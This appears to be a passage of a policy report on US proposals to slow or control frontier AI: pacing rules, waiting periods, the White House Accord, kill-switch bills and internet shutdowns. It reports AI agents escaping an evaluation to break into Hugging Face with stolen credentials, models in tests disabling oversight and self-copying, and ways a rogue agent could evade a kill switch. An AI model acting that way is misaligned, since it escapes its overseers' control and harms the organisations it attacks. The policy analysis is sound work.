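The lawsuit seeks an order that would prohibit each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Existing chatbots would remain available, as Tom's Guide notes in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The judge would not need a definition of superintelligence or a FLOP threshold, but would have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at programming and worse at medicine. The order would also freeze the ranking of the five companies, since one with a weaker model could not legally catch up with the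 leader. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could continue building more capable systems.

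## The case for slowing frontier development under government rules

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the nonprofits sued, have also asked for limits. They want development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to enforce the limits.

### From licensing to pacing

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain capability level. The agency could withdraw the license of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers. Later that month Altman and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability could grow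 each year. Congress did not create the agency, and the companies made no such agreement.

The idea of a speed limit returned in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. Workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman and other AI leaders said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so safety work can keep up, without halting development.

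In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

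The same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again, since next year's models will be even better subjects. So Amodei also needs to show that the danger is close, and he gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks was a warning. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one in that attack, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

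Some outside evidence supports the claim of acceleration. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot fully check the estimate.

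Anthropic has also tested its models on an open problem in AI safety. Noahpinion's *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement* reports that, given a similar five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Neither result shows when AI could do the whole job without people. Both support Amodei's claim that the loop has begun, but his forecast about the botnet is a personal judgment.

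He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance, while the United States kept its export controls on China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Three days later, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping.

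### Why the companies need the government

Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said that they would need government support. The likely obstacle is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without considering whether it did any good. Prosecutors can treat such an agreement as a crime, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would get fewer products and wait longer for them.

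A sincere concern for safety might not protect an agreement among AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An agreement only on how to test AI models would be much less risky than a shared schedule for training or release, since courts often weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition.

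An act of Congress would solve the problem by either exempting certain agreements from antitrust law or imposing the same duty on every company, which would make agreements unnecessary. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition.

Any company can legally slow down on its own, but it then risks losing ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A government rule that applied to every company would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

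### The five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei set out what such a law should contain (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

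The law would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only before selling it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarizes the plan in detail. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. A rule limited to commercial releases would not have covered the internal test in which agents broke into Hugging Face. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its own policy.

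Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test models for risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could follow a set procedure to block release, internal use or further training. In June, Amodei had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

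The value of that power depends on when officials may use it. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the department could have done so only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Officials can rarely show that a disaster is imminent before a model has done anything, and the November principles would let them act earlier.

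The embedded evaluators would come from the government or licensed private organizations, much like the supervisors who work inside banks. Amodei wrote in his September essay that written reports are not enough because, although Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can ask about what is missing. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could settle how much the companies may withhold.

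Another principle is a waiting period before developers may use a new model to help build its successor. This requires some arithmetic, which a separate section below covers.

The last one gives the plan its name. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a model must have at each. It could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the agency, and prefers this method to a cap on computing power. However, judging a model's abilities before training would be difficult, as it would be under the Sanders-Casar ban.

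Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, think case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Their objection is strongest against permission to start training, since evaluators can test a finished model before anyone deploys it. Even then, evaluators can confirm a dangerous ability much more easily than they can rule one out.

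Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI regulation.

### What a waiting period would do

Under the waiting period Amodei describes, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers would use the time to study the model. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear chain reaction. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has begun a trial with a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

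Suppose that a generation of models takes four months, or about 122 days, so that a company produces three a year. Suppose also that no work on the next generation can take place during the wait. The number of generations a year is then

365 / (122 + w)

where w is the wait in days. A 14-day wait reduces three generations a year to about 2.7. A wait of 60 days gives 2.0, and one of 90 days gives 1.7.

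Six generations that would otherwise take two years would take three with a 60-day wait per generation, and about three and a half with a 90-day wait. The added 12 to 18 months is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than three months.

Much of the work would continue during the wait. Engineers could collect data, build computing clusters and run experiments with the previous model. If they worked at 80% of the speed they would reach with the new model, a 90-day wait would set them back by only 18 days. The 80% figure is illustrative, and the table shows how much the delay depends on it.

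| Wait | Generations a year, no overlap | Generations a year, work continues at 80% speed | Most links a year in a chain of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4 |

The last column shows the effect that Amodei seems to care about most. If each new model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit the sequence to about four models a year, even if AI reduced the remaining work to almost nothing. The law would therefore do little to slow a company whose old models are nearly as useful as its new ones, but it could prevent the runaway that Good described, although it would not limit how much better each model was than the last.

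Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. He is partly right. If AI halved the length of a generation to 61 days, a company could produce six generations a year. With a 60-day wait and no overlap, it would produce three, as in the example above, so the rule would cancel out the acceleration. With much overlap, the rule would not do so, and an agency would have to keep extending the wait.

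Exemptions would weaken the limit further. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that in Anthropic's own trial, the company itself decides which work is exempt, and the essay doesn't mention anyone checking which jobs used the new model. A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could advance by many small steps. It would have to cover unfinished models too, since a company could use them before the countdown began.

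The rule would not apply to Chinese companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At four months a generation, that lead is one and a half to three generations. If Chinese developers kept producing three generations a year while American developers fell to 2.0 or 1.7, the Chinese developers would catch up in about 14 months to three years. Overlap would preserve the lead for longer, but only because the rule would slow American companies less.

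This estimate assumes that Chinese developers could keep up their pace without newer American models to learn from. Amodei wants tighter export controls to slow them down, and Mowshowitz lists three bills on the subject that he supports. On one measure, little of the American lead remains. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a model released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's September essay, according to Hot Air, but China and the United States have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

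### OpenAI's alternative

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what a model was doing.

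To set the thresholds, Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. But companies could compare their results only if they tested on the same text, none of their models had seen it in training, and they counted words in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model can do with a web browser and a set of stolen passwords. It has no natural human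 equivalent, so it is easier to use for ranking models than for showing how far one exceeds people.

In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could take away a company's license. The new proposal gives the government no role in enforcement and includes no numerical threshold or timetable. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Those are good reasons to want a common rule, but if competitors agreed among themselves to cap what their products can do, they would face the same antitrust problem as Amodei's second step.

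### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only arrangement that the leading American companies and the federal government have all accepted so far. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the accord covers advanced AI models in general, not only systems that surpass people. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

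Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company promised. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent board committee will receive reports from both and see that the company fixes any problems.

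No agency can enforce the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government appoints no auditor and there is no common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how it is examined. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board but cannot stop the model.

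Like Amodei's principles, the accord accepts that outsiders should assess a company's controls and that oversight should begin during training. But it has no waiting period, capability thresholds or power to block. The signatories wrote that as technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

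### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian outlet Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing in Washington. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his framework as possible a top priority, but he named no sponsor or committee for the waiting period and published no bill text.

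A bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump dismissed the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and his adviser David Sacks responded by questioning whether Amodei should be running Anthropic. A law that requires companies to wait is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless another serious incident persuades the president or many Republicans.

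Because Trump has already signed the accord, a law based on it would be easier to pass. It could require outside audits and give a regulator the right to see the results. In exchange, supporters might have to accept limits on state AI laws, and Amodei opposes such limits. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal institute LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's principles and proposes writing them into a strong federal bill, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly.

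Democrats also disagree among themselves. Representative Casar responded to Amodei's new essay by again promoting the ban on superintelligence, and Senator Sanders has said that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas.

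## The case for controls on networks, cloud services and AI agents

Bans and waiting periods would mostly restrain developers before they train or use a new model. Other proposals deal with an AI system that is already running and doing harm. Such a system is a file of weights and the computers that run it, and it affects the world mainly by sending messages through a network.

An AI agent can break into another company's systems while running entirely on its developer's servers, and the developer can end the attack by stopping the model. If the agent or a thief copies the model's weights to other machines, the developer cannot stop that copy this way. Someone with control over those machines, or the networks that connect them, would have to stop it.

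A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a gigabit a second could move it in a little over two hours. Running the copy is harder, because the weights alone would need 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Somebody would have to rent or hijack those chips and power them. That is why people who fear an escaped AI want rules for cloud companies and networks as well as for laboratories.

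### Identifying agents

The mildest proposals would help organizations find out which agents are using their systems. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsor one such bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), they planned to introduce it on 3 September, but Gottheimer's office gives the date as 9 September in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

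The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for discovering and controlling agents. An organization that followed them would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its network, verify who built and operates each one, and watch for agents that steal data or exceed their limits. It could withdraw an agent's access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and deploying agents. For other companies, the standards would be guidance.

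Engineers can already verify an agent's identity without taking a vendor's word for it. The agent's operator creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other, for example in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The agent signs each request with the secret key. A website checks the signature against the published key and refuses the request if the signature doesn't match or the key has been revoked. Infoblox, a network company that supports the bill, wants standards built on the domain name system so that agencies don't come to depend on one vendor's product.

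Signatures identify agents whose operators cooperate. A rogue agent could leave its requests unsigned or steal another agent's key. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A website could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would have to decide which unsigned visitors were people, and might ask them to prove it. Telling people from agents is much less of a problem inside an organization's network, because an employer already knows who its employees are. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill focuses on these networks, so it has little effect on anonymous browsing.

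Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted the AI AGENT Act, which would create a broader system for consumers' agents. A summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to show websites valid authorization, and in return they would have a guaranteed right to use certain large online platforms. Users could switch agents freely. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), certification by a recognized body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that others would have to prove that a certified agent had broken the rules. An injured person could use the registry to identify whom to sue, but the firm notes that liability remains unsettled when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction and exceeds its authority.

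How far such rules reach beyond AI depends on their definitions. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, 2026), a House bill, defines a "bot" as software that retrieves, scans or otherwise accesses a website, with examples including AI agents, clients and user agents. "User agent" is a technical term that includes web browsers, so the definition, read literally, covers ordinary browsers.

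### Checking who rents the computers

An AI system that needs 13 chips will probably find them in a cloud data center, where customers rent computers by the hour. Banks must verify their customers' identities, but a cloud company may know little more about a customer than an e-mail address and a payment card.

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to change that. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The department could have restricted or forbidden accounts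 for particular people or countries.

The rule's identity checks came from an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, the day before he left office, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. Its training reports came from Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The department did not finish the rule before Biden's term ended. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left his own earlier order in place. The rule seems to have stalled since then.

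Even a finished rule would have had large gaps as a defense against an escaped AI. It covered foreign customers, so a system using a stolen American identity would have passed as a domestic customer. The required reports concerned training, but an escaped model needs computers to run on, and an order for 13 chips looks like ordinary business. The rule did not cover providers outside the United States unless they resold American services. The checks would have been more useful against the department's intended targets, which were foreign hackers and foreign companies training large models on American hardware.

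They would still have helped after an incident. An investigator who finds that an attack came from a rented server needs to know who is paying for the server and which others the same customer rents. But cloud companies would hold more personal information about millions of harmless customers, and a hacker could steal it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known proposal for stopping a dangerous system is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A kill switch here is a required means of suspending an AI system or cutting its access to computers and networks. Under the bill, companies would have to maintain and operate the switches for their own models, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its switch.

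Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

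The secretary could then order a response proportionate to the incident, such as suspending certain accounts or shutting the model down. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Inspectors would verify that it had done so. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

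Only large companies would have to comply. To be covered, a company must offer its AI technology to outside users and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The technology must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing.

That threshold can be translated into operations. Suppose that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an illustrative price. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the threshold is

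4 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

This is about six times the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which would cost less than $9 million at the same rental price. If rental prices fell by half, a developer could do twice as much training before the law applied. The department would have to update the definitions every year, so it could correct for this.

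The bill's list of incidents is broad, since only one item requires deaths or damage. A programming agent that secretly altered its own safety restrictions would count as a loss-of-control scenario even if nobody was hurt, and the main protection against an excessive response would be the requirement of proportionality. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which inspired the bill, might therefore not have triggered it, because the attack began in an evaluation. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing", though, so the outcome would be uncertain.

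Unreleased models raise a similar problem. A company qualifies by offering "such technology" to others and earning money from it, so a model that only its own staff can use doesn't count. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was still in internal testing. Amodei wants his rules to cover internal use for this reason, and Lieu and Moran could cover it too by adding a few words.

The reporting deadline is another weakness, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under the bill its report would have been due 22 days after the attack ended. The reporting rule is therefore better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping them, although the secretary could act sooner on information from a victim or an intelligence agency.

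Besides Hugging Face, Lieu's argument for the bill draws on the government's treatment of Anthropic. According to his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the block was temporary and came about a month before the bill. This is a strong point in the bill's favor, because officials who believe a model is dangerous will look for some way to stop it, and a law written for the purpose can specify the evidence they need and the company's right to appeal. But the bill would only partly replace this kind of improvisation, since it requires an incident, whereas Commerce acted because of what Anthropic's models were able to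 do.

Supporters also say that the switch would help the industry. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that let people drive fast. He expects developers with reliable controls to release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, most companies have a good reason to install the controls without a law, and the law would matter mainly for careless ones. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll shows support for the bill's requirement on companies, but it is weaker evidence of support for letting Homeland Security order a shutdown.

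Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials are "far more likely" to misuse it or create new problems with it. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. The bill's requirements are general enough to allow this, since a company could keep a shutdown procedure on paper and rarely practice it. Regular drills with an inspector present would answer this objection better than dropping the requirement.

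The penalties may be too small to deter the richest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue requirement, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, enough to cover the fine. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, and executives are less likely to defy a judge.

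Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the measure, H.R. 9917, as under deliberation. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

### The AI Emergency Button Act and state action

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, warned that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, put an AI model beyond effective human control. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch, but the government would have no power to order its use, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Companies would decide when to shut a model down, and no official would first have to find that it was dangerous.

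Kennedy's approach avoids a slow or politically motivated order from Washington. A model's operator also knows more than an official about what the model is doing. But a company that shuts down a popular model loses revenue, angers its customers and may have to compensate them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, points out that a company might never find it rational to use the switch if it were not liable for the damage from leaving the model on. Kennedy's bill would therefore work best alongside strict liability rules, while Lieu's depends more on well-informed officials.

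On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay. Paul's example shows why a bill needs a clear threshold. Lieu's revenue and computing tests would exempt most makers of medical software, although a hospital program built on a covered model would still stop working if the model did.

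Paul's objection ended the attempt to pass the bill quickly, and the bill did not come to a vote. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections.

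California's governor issued an executive order on AI in the same month. Such an order can direct state agencies and influence what the state buys, but it can't replace a law like Lieu's, because a governor generally needs authority from a statute to make a private developer shut down a model.

### What a company's switch would miss

Cutting off one company's model might not stop a rogue agent, because the agent could switch to another company's. An agent combines a model with a harness, the program that passes instructions to the model, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, observes that a harness can be very short and run almost anywhere. If OpenAI cut off its model, the harness could send the same instructions to a model from Anthropic or a Chinese company. The agent might perform worse, but it would still have its notes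 and any passwords it had stolen.

A company also cannot recall an open-weight model. An order could make OpenAI remove gpt-oss-120B from its own services, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

Lieu replies that the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, are the ones already breaking into companies. He made this argument when he called for quick passage on 6 August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It is a good reply for now, because a switch that covers the most capable systems is worth having even if it misses weaker ones. It will be less convincing if open-weight models become as capable as the systems that attacked Hugging Face, since such models could be dangerous even if those systems were no longer the most advanced.

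The model must also be unable to tamper with the switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If the shutdown command runs on the same computers as the agent, an agent with enough access could change it. A separate control network, or a person who can cut the power, would be harder to interfere with. The bill requires companies to be able to shut down a model but leaves these details to the department, which would publish voluntary standards within 180 days.

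The same features make a shutdown harmful to innocent users. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model that one customer's agent has misused, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the question of how businesses would keep operating under a government order. Shutting down a model that companies use to detect intruders could also help another attacker.

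Lieu and Moran's proposal addresses some of this. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The rules could provide for slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. If an agent was working through a single account, suspending that account might be enough. These options would reduce the damage from a mistaken order, but an earlier version may have the same fault, and a hospital can switch to a backup only if someone has already installed and tested it.

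### Shutting down the public internet

If copies of a dangerous AI had spread to computers around the world, no developer could shut them all down. Some people therefore ask whether governments could turn off the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025), Vermeer examined this idea and two other last resorts: a nuclear explosion in space that would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system.

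The internet consists of more than 70,000 independently run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Governments could order operators to withdraw those announcements, which would leave traffic without a route. They could also try to disable the domain name system, or cut power and cables at the places where networks connect.

Vermeer concluded that the internet's redundancy would make a complete shutdown very difficult. Networks reroute traffic when connections fail, and many companies own private links. The domain name system runs on many duplicate servers, and software that has already stored a numerical address can connect without it. Rival governments and thousands of operators would have to act at nearly the same time. If 99% of 70,000 networks shut down, 700 would remain, and any that were still linked to one another could carry an AI's messages.

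A successful shutdown would isolate the copies without erasing them. Copies on machines that still had power would keep running and could resume contact when the network returned, unless somebody had found and cleaned those machines first. Meanwhile, people would lose card payments, deliveries, access to medical records and much of their telephone service, and the officials directing the response would lose many of their own communications. In Vermeer's analysis, a global shutdown would do enormous damage and probably still fail.

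A single government can disconnect its own country much more easily, particularly if a few companies provide most of the connections. Egypt's government did so during protests in January 2011, when the main providers quickly withdrew nearly all their routes. The shutdown lasted about five days, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated its direct cost at $90 million. The Taliban disconnected Afghanistan for about two days in the autumn of 2025, disrupting banks and flights. Neither shutdown would have done much to stop an AI with copies in other countries.

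Governments often use this power for reasons unrelated to a technical emergency. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, then the highest number it had recorded. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. The most common triggers were armed conflicts and protests, and some governments cut connections to stop students from cheating in exams. The count includes regional shutdowns and blocks on particular services, so most were much smaller than Egypt's.

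In 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose protective measures on the owners of critical infrastructure. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". Lieberman denied that it was one, but he also told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

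The sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress extended to wire communications in 1942, allows the president to close wire facilities during a war or the threat of one. Their bill limited each emergency to 30 days, and a Senate committee amended it to require Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. After Egypt's internet shutdown, the sponsors introduced a new version that expressly denied the president authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version, and the wartime power remained law.

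The AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security no authority over internet providers, and people could still send e-mail and read the news after the department had shut down a model. Evidence from Egypt or Myanmar is therefore a poor argument against the bill as a whole. It is a better argument against the clause that requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the product's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could include such suspensions in an emergency order. An official could use that clause against a critic who relied on the model for work, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill also lacks an expiry date for orders, a protection that Lieberman and his colleagues included in 2010.

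## The charge that regulation protects the leading companies

Most companies fight new regulation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for some of the rules that would govern them. Critics think they do this because a rule that costs a leading company a little may cost its competitors far more, so the leader gains an advantage. Economists developed this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI.

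### Stigler and Yandle

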